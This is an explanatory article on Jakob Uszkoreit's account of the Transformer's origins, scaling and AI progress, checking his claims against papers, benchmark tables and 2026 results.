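# Jakob Uszkoreit on the pace of AI progress, scaling and the limits of the Transformer

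## Machine translation at Google and the origin of the Transformer

Jakob Uszkoreit is a computer scientist who helped invent the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on examples. A large language model is a big neural network trained to predict text. Uszkoreit came to Google as an intern in 2005, gave up a PhD to return, and worked on Google Translate and later in deep learning research, including in the Google Brain group. He and seven colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). In 2021, VentureBeat reported, he and Rhiju Das of Stanford University founded Inceptive, which uses neural networks to design RNA molecules for medicines.

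Uszkoreit's views on the pace of AI progress and on what larger models can do grew out of his work on machine translation. The computer science bibliography dblp lists his papers on statistical translation from 2008 and his work on neural attention only from 2016, so he has worked with both methods. He told this story at length on a podcast with Vijay Pande, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), transcribed as *Using AI to Take Bio Farther with Jakob Uszkoreit* (Pande, Uszkoreit and Webb, 2023).

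### Data, speed and a ceiling

Google Translate was at first a statistical system that counted how often phrases matched each other in existing translations and used those counts to assemble the most probable output. Outsiders often laughed at it. Uszkoreit says the team responded by making the algorithms simpler rather than more sophisticated, so that they could train on more and more text. This was an early form of scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Eventually, the statistical method stopped yielding improvements.

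Published scores loosely fit that account. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes GNMT, the company's first neural translator. On a standard English-to-German test, a phrase-based statistical system scored 20.7 BLEU and GNMT scored 24.6. (BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one.) The new method overtook the old one, but these scores don't show how much further the old one could have improved.

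GNMT was a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a running summary forward. Such networks trained slowly. To Uszkoreit's knowledge, Google never trained GNMT on all the text it had already collected for the statistical systems. The training details make his recollection plausible. On a public English-French dataset of 36 million sentence pairs, GNMT trained for about six days on 96 graphics chips (GPUs). It took two million steps of 128 pairs each, or roughly seven passes through the data. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times as large, so one pass through them at the same speed would have taken from about three months to more than two years. The estimate doesn't confirm his recollection, because Google could have added chips and the GNMT team did not state what share of the internal data it used.

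Slow training also limited how many experiments researchers could run. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) reported that a neural translation model usually took days to weeks of GPU time to train. Their comparison of designs took several hundred runs and more than 250,000 GPU hours.

The solution came from work on Google's search engine. About two years before the Transformer paper, Uszkoreit and his colleagues were working on search tasks with three or four orders of magnitude more training data. They tried networks that ignored word order almost entirely. These networks averaged the representations of all the words, or of pairs of neighboring words, and passed the average through a few plain layers. They could confuse a request for all nearby restaurants except Italian ones with a request for all Italian restaurants except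 nearby ones. Yet Uszkoreit told Pande and colleagues that these crude networks beat the recurrent ones, at least when they trained on more data. They got through far more examples because they trained 10 or 20 times faster, and in some cases 100 times faster.

Uszkoreit gave no accuracy figures for the search experiments. The closest published result is probably in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), which he co-wrote with Parikh, Täckström and colleagues. Their network judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It matched related words across the two sentences, compared each match separately, and added up the results. Without any information on word order, it got 86.3% right with 382,000 parameters. The best earlier recurrent network got the same score with 3.4 million. This supports Uszkoreit's claim that a crude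 parallel network can match an elaborate sequential one. His other claim, that faster networks win because they can train on more data, still rests on his word, because both networks learned from the same half a million or so sentence pairs.

Word order still mattered. Parikh and colleagues improved their score to 86.8% by also letting words within a sentence influence each other and adding rough information about the distance between them. Even this version wrongly labeled "horses are riding in a carriage pulled by a dog" as following from a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with people and a dog in it. German makes the problem worse because a verb at the end of a sentence can change the meaning of everything before it, and looking at small groups of neighboring words can't capture that. Uszkoreit wanted a network that kept the parallel speed of averaging but could still connect distant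 words.

### Self-attention, step by step

Uszkoreit's solution was self-attention, the operation by which a Transformer updates each word's representation with information from every other word, weighted by relevance. He explained it in July 2025 in *The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine*, an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, using the sentence "The frog didn't cross the road because it was too tired," which can only be understood by working out what "it" refers to.

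A recurrent network takes the eleven words in order. Whatever it has stored about "frog" must survive five further updates before the network reaches "it", and "road" is closer. A Transformer processes all eleven positions at once. For the word "it", one pass goes like this:

1. Compare the representation of "it" with that of every word in the sentence, which gives one score per word.
2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
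3. Take the weighted average of information from all the words.
4. Pass the result through a small network, and use the output as the new representation of "it".

The network does the same for the other ten words at the same time, then repeats the procedure with the revised representations. In Uszkoreit's telling, "frog" and "road" both contribute strongly to "it" in the first pass, since the pronoun could refer to either. In a later pass, "tired" also contributes. The network has learned in training, without anyone programming the rule, that inanimate things don't get tired, so the representation of "it" shifts toward "frog".

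Vaswani and colleagues express the core of the operation in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

- $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of numbers with one row per word. The network multiplies each word's current representation by three learned sets of numbers to get the word's query (a row of $Q$), key (a row of $K$) and value (a row of $V$).
- $QK^{T}$ multiplies every query by every key, where the $T$ means that rows and columns of $K$ swap places. The result is a square table with a score for each pair of words.
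- $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, 64 in the 2017 translators. If those entries vary independently with variance 1, the scores have variance $d$, so dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings their typical size back to 1. Very large scores would push nearly all the weight onto one word and make training stall.
- softmax replaces each score $x$ with $e^{x}$ and divides by the total of its row, which yields positive weights that add up to 1.
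- Multiplying by $V$ takes the weighted average of the values.

For example, suppose the scaled scores for "it" in the first pass are 3 for "frog", 3 for "road" and 0 for the other nine words. Then "frog" and "road" each get a weight of 0.41, and every other word gets 0.02. If the score for "frog" rises to 5 in a later pass, its weight rises to 0.84 and the weight of "road" falls to 0.11.

Uszkoreit gave an earlier example like the frog in a Google blog post from the time of the paper, Uszkoreit (2017), *Transformer*. He used two sentences, one in which "it" refers to an animal and one in which it refers to a street. French needs a different pronoun for each. The Transformer translated both correctly, which Google Translate at the time did not, and a plot of the attention weights showed the emphasis moving from one noun to the other. This is evidence that the mechanism can work as described,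 but the plot covers one chosen example and only one of the eight sets of weights ("heads") that each layer computes in parallel.

Uszkoreit said in 2025 that an average sentence in prose has about twenty words, so a recurrent network needs about twenty steps, one after another. A Transformer needs perhaps five or six rounds of revision, and within each round a GPU can work on all the words together. That estimate fits the results of Vaswani and colleagues, who tried different numbers of layers on English-to-German development data and got BLEU scores of 23.7 with two, 25.3 with four, 25.8 with six and 25.5 with eight. The parallel work saves time in reading and in training, but the trained model still writes its translation one word at a time.

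Self-attention compares every word with every word, so a sentence of $n$ words needs $n \times n$ scores, and doubling its length quadruples the work. The frog sentence needs 121 scores, a twenty-word sentence 400 and a forty-word sentence 1,600. According to the paper, a self-attention layer takes on the order of $n^{2}D$ operations and a recurrent layer $nD^{2}$, where $D$ is the length of a word's representation (512 in the smaller translator). Self-attention therefore takes fewer operations when the text has fewer words than $D$, which is true of nearly all sentences but not of books.

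### The 2017 results

"Attention Is All You Need" credits Uszkoreit, in its author note, with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention and with starting the effort to test the idea. It credits others with much of the remaining work, including Noam Shazeer with the scaled form of attention in the formula above. Uszkoreit has said that no single event prompted the effort. Chance also helped, because Illia Polosukhin, who managed much of Uszkoreit's organization, had decided to leave Google and had a few months left with the company's computers and nothing to lose. (Automatic transcripts of the podcast garble his name, and the summary attached to one What's Your Problem? transcript wrongly names Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.) The design then took many months to become competitive.

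Vaswani and colleagues give the following scores and estimates of the number of arithmetic operations used in training. An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models. ConvS2S and MoE were other leading neural translators of the time.

| Model | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Cost, German | Cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, single | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
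| ConvS2S, single | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE, single | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In 2025 Uszkoreit remembered reaching the best scores with "about 10 times less energy or training compute spend". His 2017 blog post was more careful and put the speed-up at "up to an order of magnitude". The table supports the more careful wording, and ten is a reasonable round number but not a measurement. On French, the big Transformer took about six times less computation than a single GNMT and 48 times less than the GNMT ensemble. On German, it took the same as a single GNMT and more than twice as much as ConvS2S, but scored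 much higher than both. The base model beat every earlier German result with a seventh of the computation of a single GNMT, but came last on French.

The training compute figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed per chip. GNMT's French figure corresponds to the six days on 96 GPUs and seems to leave out about three further days of refinement, so the actual reduction in compute for French was probably somewhat larger. Uszkoreit recalled that by the time of the conference, a single GPU could match the quality of the eight-GPU runs. The paper includes only eight-GPU runs, so his recollection can't be checked against it.

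The Transformer's French score is 41.8 in the paper's table and abstract, but 41.0 in its text and 41.1 in the abstract in the conference's records, which also gives 27.5 for German. With 41.0 or 41.1, the Transformer still beats every earlier single model, but not the best ensemble. Differences this small may not matter to readers anyway. When the GNMT team raised its French score by 0.8 BLEU through refinement, human raters did not prefer the result. The lead on German is about two points and looks more solid.

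Later work removed most of the doubt. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports training the big Transformer on 16 machines to 29.3 BLEU on German in 85 minutes and 43.2 on French in eight and a half hours. The same experiments complicate the old faith in data at Google Translate, because adding Paracrawl, a collection of translations gathered from the web, raised the German score by half a point but lowered the French score by 1.1. Faster training makes it possible to use more text, but the text must be good enough or the training must treat it differently.

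Large language models take the second route. Each 2017 translation model learned one language pair from scratch, whereas developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, a model learns from a very large general dataset. Post-training then uses human examples, ratings or checkable tasks to make the model useful. Uszkoreit described much the same division to Pande and colleagues. He said one of the main lessons of generative AI was to train a model on everything even remotely related to the problem, then tune it with a smaller amount of cleaner data.

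### The interviews and the interests behind them

The account above draws on these public statements by Uszkoreit:

- **August 2017:** the blog post on Google's research site, written while he worked there.
- **January 2023:** the a16z podcast with Vijay Pande, on translation, the Transformer and biology.
- **2023:** an interview with VentureBeat about Inceptive.
- **July 2025:** the conversation with the journalist Jacob Goldstein on *What's Your Problem?*, a podcast from the publisher Pushkin.

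Uszkoreit heads Inceptive, an AI company, and gains if people expect a lot from the technology. Two hosts of his conversations, a16z and the chip maker Nvidia, share that interest because they were among the investors from whom Inceptive raised $100 million. This is a bigger problem for his forecasts than for his account of the history of translation, which can be checked against papers from the time. His 2026 appearances found so far concern medicine, so his most recent detailed account of the Transformer is from July 2025.

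## ChatGPT and the speed of AI progress

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In July 2025, on *What's Your Problem?*, Jacob Goldstein asked Uszkoreit whether developments since the Transformer paper had surprised him. Uszkoreit said many aspects had, though he and his colleagues had seen by 2018 or 2019 that something exciting was going on. ChatGPT still surprised him because it "didn't go way beyond" the language models of a few years before, yet it suddenly became the world's fastest-growing consumer product. He was making two claims, that ChatGPT was a modest step in capability and that people took it up at record speed, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

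Earlier in Uszkoreit's career, the public had made the opposite mistake. He told Pande and colleagues that the people who laughed at Google Translate also asked whether it would ever work and said they didn't think so.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The models Uszkoreit had in mind probably begin with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could stay coherent for a page or more, and about half of its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. It also made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

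Google had a capable chatbot less than a year later. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Crowd workers chatted with it about anything they liked and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was meant to catch evasive bots. In a related test, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Meena averaged 79% on the two questions, against 86% for people, and beat the other chatbots in the comparison by at least 23 points.

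GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called their method a relatively straightforward scaling up of GPT-2's. GPT-3 stood out because it could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. In *LaMDA*, published in January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) presented a Google model with up to 137 billion parameters that succeeded Meena. They tuned it on crowd workers' ratings of its replies and let it consult a search system, a translator and a calculator.

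Little in ChatGPT was therefore new. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had taken a GPT-3.5 model, which finished training early that year, and tuned it with human feedback by the same methods it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model for following instructions. John Schulman, who led the work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that anyone who put a chat interface on OpenAI's previous instruction-following model would have come "decently close", although that model's answers were less accurate about facts and about its own limits. He also named Meena and LaMDA as forerunners. Judging from the examples in Google's papers, he thought they were better suited to playing a character for fun than to practical work like rewriting code. Meena's score covers only casual conversation, so it can't show whether he was right.

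The step looks larger on knowledge tests. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and they tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on it themselves. The score for DeepMind's Gopher comes from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), and those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The dates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are when training ended.

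| Model | Date | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25% |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 32.4% |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | early 2022 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 86.4% |
| Experts (estimate) | | 89.8% |

GPT-2 had extra training on question answering before the test, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even without it, GPT-3 was 46 points short of the expert estimate and GPT-3.5 was only 20 points short. Closing more than half of the gap in under two years is more than modest progress.

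GPT-3.5 was not exceptional among its contemporaries, though. OpenAI listed Google's U-PaLM, a rival language model, at 70.7%. Uszkoreit's claim is about right if it means that ChatGPT was the same kind of system as its predecessors and no better than the best models of 2022. But he compared it with models from "a few years before", and by that standard he understated how much the models had learned.

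### Why adoption jumped

The evidence for the adoption claim is stronger. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) gives 57 million for the end of December, so the user base grew by about 75 percent in a month. UBS based its estimate on web traffic data rather than OpenAI's own counts, but even if it was off by 30 or 40 percent, ChatGPT still grew faster than Instagram.

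OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT's success. Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot before its release and "no one really raved about it". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, gathered similar recollections for ChatGPT's third birthday, including a *Forbes* report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that fall in favor of more specialized products, then returned to it in November when those failed to catch on inside the company.

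These accounts support Uszkoreit, but OpenAI's employees were unusual judges of ChatGPT because they already had GPT-4, which had finished training in August, and ChatGPT looked weak next to it. Most of the public had never used anything like GPT-3, so they saw several years of progress at once, in a free product that needed no instructions.

Schulman thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality and because people learned from each other what to do with it. He also thought it might have been "slightly above threshold" in how rarely it made things up. Only this last reason concerns what the model could do, and it involves a small improvement that mattered because it crossed a threshold.

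The timing of releases also distorts the apparent speed of progress. The public got GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so the two seemed to come in quick succession, although training of the underlying models had ended roughly half a year apart. Google's delay made progress look slower, because the company had described Meena in January 2020 but did not turn it into a widely available product. Uszkoreit attributed the general pattern to how Google was organized. Its deep learning groups had started before the technology had any applications, so they were unusually far removed from the product teams. As a result, the company was probably still underusing the technology when it was about to become important.

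### Steady progress and sudden results

Uszkoreit's general view of progress would explain the surprise. McLennan asked him about the incremental nature of scientific progress in *The big interview*, a 2024 article for the trade publication pharmaphorum. Uszkoreit answered that people want revolutions because that is how they tell stories, but that nearly all the revolutions he had witnessed were "incremental progress that eventually reaches some kind of tipping point". He also called it a misconception that AI systems "just work". Making them work for language, he said, took large amounts of human-annotated data, repeated product revisions and many small tricks on top of a big model.

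Steady improvement could produce a sudden change. Suppose a task needs ten steps, every step must be right, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. Its chance of completing the task correctly is $p^{10}$, or $p^{t}$ for a task of $t$ steps.

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of finishing ten steps | Longest task with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 11% | 3 steps |
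| 95% | 5 | 60% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 1 | 90% | 68 steps |

A user who gives the model ten-step tasks would find it useless at 80% accuracy per step, unreliable at 95% and handy at 99%. The improvement from 95% to 99% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it removes four out of five errors and makes tasks five times as long feasible. Whether it counts as "incremental" therefore depends on whether one measures single steps or whole tasks.

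Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Their experiment shows that the first two assumptions can fail badly. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99%, it would have had about an even chance of completing 68.

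Part of the reason was that earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes later on. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. A model that checks its work can also do better than the formula predicts, because it can recover from mistakes that the formula counts as failures. The table therefore illustrates fairly well why thresholds exist, but it is a poor guide to where they lie for a real system.

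GPT-4 showed both steady and sudden progress. OpenAI used smaller models, trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would guess the next piece of text. But on a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth. The leap looks more startling partly because it is measured by rank, though the scores themselves also improved a lot, from 213 to 298 out of 400.

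### The index and the puzzle test in 2026

Two measurements published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allow a harder test of this view. Both use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In a data insight from September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* then reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate, and Epoch judged that the new score beat the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days, so the jump doesn't seem specific to one model.

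Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from interactive environments, rose much more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He reported a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

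The index is the better evidence for steady progress. The best score climbed at a fairly regular pace for two years, and the November jump was only a modest departure from that trend. But any index that pools many tests tends to look smooth, because scores on different tests jump at different times. The index could therefore climb steadily even if the underlying abilities improved in sudden leaps.

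ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with this view, though a tipping point could also produce a leap on one test. When every model scores close to zero on a test, the scores can't show improvement until some model rises above that level. Something similar happened on MMLU, where Hendrycks and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. On an older test of everyday reasoning, the smaller versions were already well above chance, and scores improved more evenly with size.

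The formula gives a rough idea of how much hidden progress ARC-AGI-3 would require. Treat the score, for the sake of argument, as the chance of completing a long chain of steps. Going from 1% to 70.3% then means cutting the error rate per step by a factor of about 13:

$$\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.703}\approx 13$$

For a chain of 100 steps, accuracy per step would have to rise from 95.5% to 99.6% in eight months. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding by the research organization METR that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling every seven months. At the pace that trend implies, cutting the error rate thirteenfold would take a little over two years. The comparison is crude, since METR's figure is from 2025 and concerns other tasks, but it suggests that compounding can't account for the whole leap and that the underlying improvement was itself fast.

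Some of the speed of progress came from changes outside the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard setup. This fits Uszkoreit's remark about tweaks and tricks, and it makes the score a less direct measure of how much the models themselves improved.

Neither measure can show whether Uszkoreit is right, partly because both steady progress and a sudden leap would fit his view. He did not say how small a step must be to count as incremental, or how to recognize a tipping point before it arrives. The missing evidence is the error rate per step on ARC-AGI-3 for each model released between March and November. If errors fell a little with every release, he would be right about this case, but if one model accounted for most of the drop, it would be a revolution in the ordinary sense.

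## Whether larger Transformers are enough

OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mainly by scaling up a Transformer, and the result was much more capable. People who conclude from such cases that "scaling works" may mean any of three claims:

- More scale helps. A model with more parameters, data and training computation does better than a smaller one of the same kind.
- The same recipe is sufficient. Developers can get the abilities they want by adding scale and nothing else.
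- The Transformer is the final design. Nothing will replace it.

Uszkoreit has spent much of his career showing that scale helps. He has also said that a large pre-trained model is not enough to make a useful product, which is a reason not to rely on scaling pre-training alone. He expects designs to keep changing, but he doesn't seem to have said whether scaling will stall or whether something will replace the Transformer.

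### Images and built-in structure

The best evidence for scale from Uszkoreit's own research concerns images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a nearly unmodified Transformer could classify photographs. Uszkoreit was one of its twelve authors.

The standard tool at the time was the convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across a picture. Its design assumes that neighboring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer drops most of this built-in structure. It cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and processes the squares like the words of a sentence. Comparing individual pixels would take too much computation. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, so self-attention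 would need about 2.5 billion scores, whereas 196 squares need only 38,416.

At the start of training, the position codes carry no information about which squares are neighbors. The network has to learn that from examples, so the number of examples matters a lot. The team pre-trained the same models on three labeled image collections, the largest internal to Google, then tuned and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

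| Pre-training set | Images | 86M-parameter model | 307M-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

With the smallest dataset, the larger Vision Transformer did worse than the smaller one, and convolutional networks beat both. With more data, the Vision Transformers overtook the convolutional networks. The team also compared a small Vision Transformer with a convolutional network that needed a similar amount of computation, using random portions of JFT-300M. The Transformer was much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more.

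Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means built-in structure. At full size and with some extra refinements, their 307-million-parameter model scored 87.8%, against 87.5% for the best convolutional network trained on the same images, and took about a fifteenth of the computing time. The team warned that other training choices may have contributed to the difference in computing time. In a more controlled comparison, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation for the same quality.

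More scale clearly helped, but the gains required a lot of computation. In the controlled comparison, the Vision Transformer that used the most computation used 77 times as much as the one that used the least, and had an error rate of 11.9% instead of 19.3%. On average, each doubling of computation reduced the error rate by about 7% in relative terms. The team saw no sign of performance levelling off within this range.

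Besides scale, the model benefited from the labels on JFT-300M's images, which came from 18,000 categories. When the team instead pre-trained the 86-million-parameter model to fill in hidden parts of unlabeled pictures, it reached 79.9%, about four points less than with labels. They described this experiment as preliminary, so although their method of learning without labels was weaker, labels may not be indispensable.

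The Vision Transformer experiments support Uszkoreit's advice for biology, though the two seem at first to conflict. He told Pande and colleagues in January 2023 that networks that mimic known physics would remain "an incredibly powerful way of actually saving computation" and of reducing the need for data. He also complained that people who apply Transformers to biology usually ignore the existence of time and the fact that the laws of physics stay the same. In the image experiments, built-in structure helped when images were scarce, and biology is still short of data. The experiments count against keeping such structure only once there is enough data to learn the same patterns.

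### Easy and hard problems

In March 2024, seven of the Transformer paper's eight authors appeared on stage at an Nvidia conference. According to Nvidia's account, *You Transformed the World* (2024), they expected future models to use adaptive computation, which means spending more computation on hard problems than on easy ones. Uszkoreit described it as "spending the right amount of effort and ultimately energy on a given problem". The group agreed that two plus two should be worked out on a calculator rather than by a Transformer with a trillion parameters.

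The arithmetic behind the example is simple. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a trillion parameters require

$$2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{operations per token}.$$

If "2 + 2 =" counts as four tokens, the model performs about eight trillion operations, or two trillion per token, before it outputs "4". It also performs about two trillion for a token in the middle of a difficult proof. Self-attention adds some operations, but how many depends on the length of the text, not its difficulty.

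Uszkoreit had worked on a remedy six years earlier. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, which he co-wrote, replaced the Transformer's fixed stack of different layers with a single layer that the network applies again and again. One version could also stop early at each word:

1. The shared layer revises the representation of every word.
2. The network computes a halting probability for each word and adds it to that word's running total.
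3. Once a word's total gets close to 1, the word stops changing, and the network just copies its representation forward.
4. The process ends when every word has stopped or the network reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Suppose the halting probabilities for "the" are 0.7 and 0.4. Processing of that word stops after two rounds. An ambiguous "it" with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gets four rounds.

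The team tested this on short artificial stories with questions about them. The network used an average of 2.3 rounds per position when the answer depended on one fact from the story, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. It had therefore learned to do more computation on harder questions, although the number of rounds varied widely within each group.

Its accuracy came mainly from repeating a single layer rather than from early stopping. Trained on all 20 kinds of question at once, with the larger of two training sets, an ordinary Transformer got 22.1% of answers wrong. Repeating a single layer reduced that to 0.47%, and adding early stopping reduced it to 0.29%. In translation, the repeated layer improved the English-to-German score by 0.9 BLEU, but early stopping made results slightly worse.

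Early stopping is also poorly suited to modern chips. If a GPU processes all the words together, it can't finish until the last word has stopped, so stopping early on easy words may not save time in practice. Researchers have kept working on the idea. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) combines a repeated layer, early stopping and extra memory slots, but its model has 3.2 million parameters, about 300,000 times fewer than the trillion-parameter model in the example.

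Large language models acquired adaptive computation by a different route. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes about as much computation as before, but the model can write more tokens for a hard problem, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. With a trillion parameters, 200 tokens of reasoning would take 400 trillion operations and 10,000 tokens would take 20 quadrillion, 50 times as many. The model still uses more computation per token than it needs for two plus two. But a Transformer can now vary how much computation it uses on a problem without a new architecture, which weakens one reason for replacing it.

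Extra reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries.

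The researchers ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high and low reasoning effort. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, low effort cut this score from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual tasks, it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Averages over 18 models showed the same contrast between symbolic and visual tasks, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. One likely explanation, which Kelly and colleagues did not test, is that written reasoning can only use what the network has already extracted from the picture. If the network has misjudged where an arrow points, reasoning for longer won't correct the mistake.

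Their failure rates are also inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had answered wrongly. The visual weakness doesn't look permanent. At its highest effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on visual tasks, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. The margins of error overlap slightly, but the difference suggests that better training or design can fix some errors that longer reasoning can't.

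### What pre-training leaves out

Uszkoreit has been most definite about training. He told McLennan in 2024 that a large pre-trained model was "not enough", then listed the human-annotated data and tweaks that language models had needed.

OpenAI had published strong evidence two years earlier that human data is important. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI paid people to write sample answers and to rank the model's outputs. It trained a second network to predict the rankings, then tuned GPT-3 to produce answers that this network scored highly, without changing GPT-3's architecture.

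The human judges preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On these prompts, post-training improved the answers more than a 135-fold increase in size did, in the judges' view. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This figure fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples to imitate, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use.

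The small model did not necessarily know more than the large one. The judges rated how well answers served users of OpenAI's service, and a knowledgeable model can score badly if it ignores the request. InstructGPT also started from a pre-trained model, so the result shows that pre-training needs supplementing, not that developers can skip it.

Post-training has changed since, as a 2025 comparison of two models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shows. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained model as V3. R1's training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a reward. R1 was rewarded mostly for answers that a program could check. The two models are equally large, so size can't explain why R1 did so much better than V3 in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

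R1 supports Uszkoreit's point that pre-training is not enough, but it also makes his list of what else a model needs out of date. When a program can check the answer, developers can replace much of the human annotation with automatic rewards. They still rely on human judgment for tasks like writing a tactful letter, because no program can reliably grade the result.

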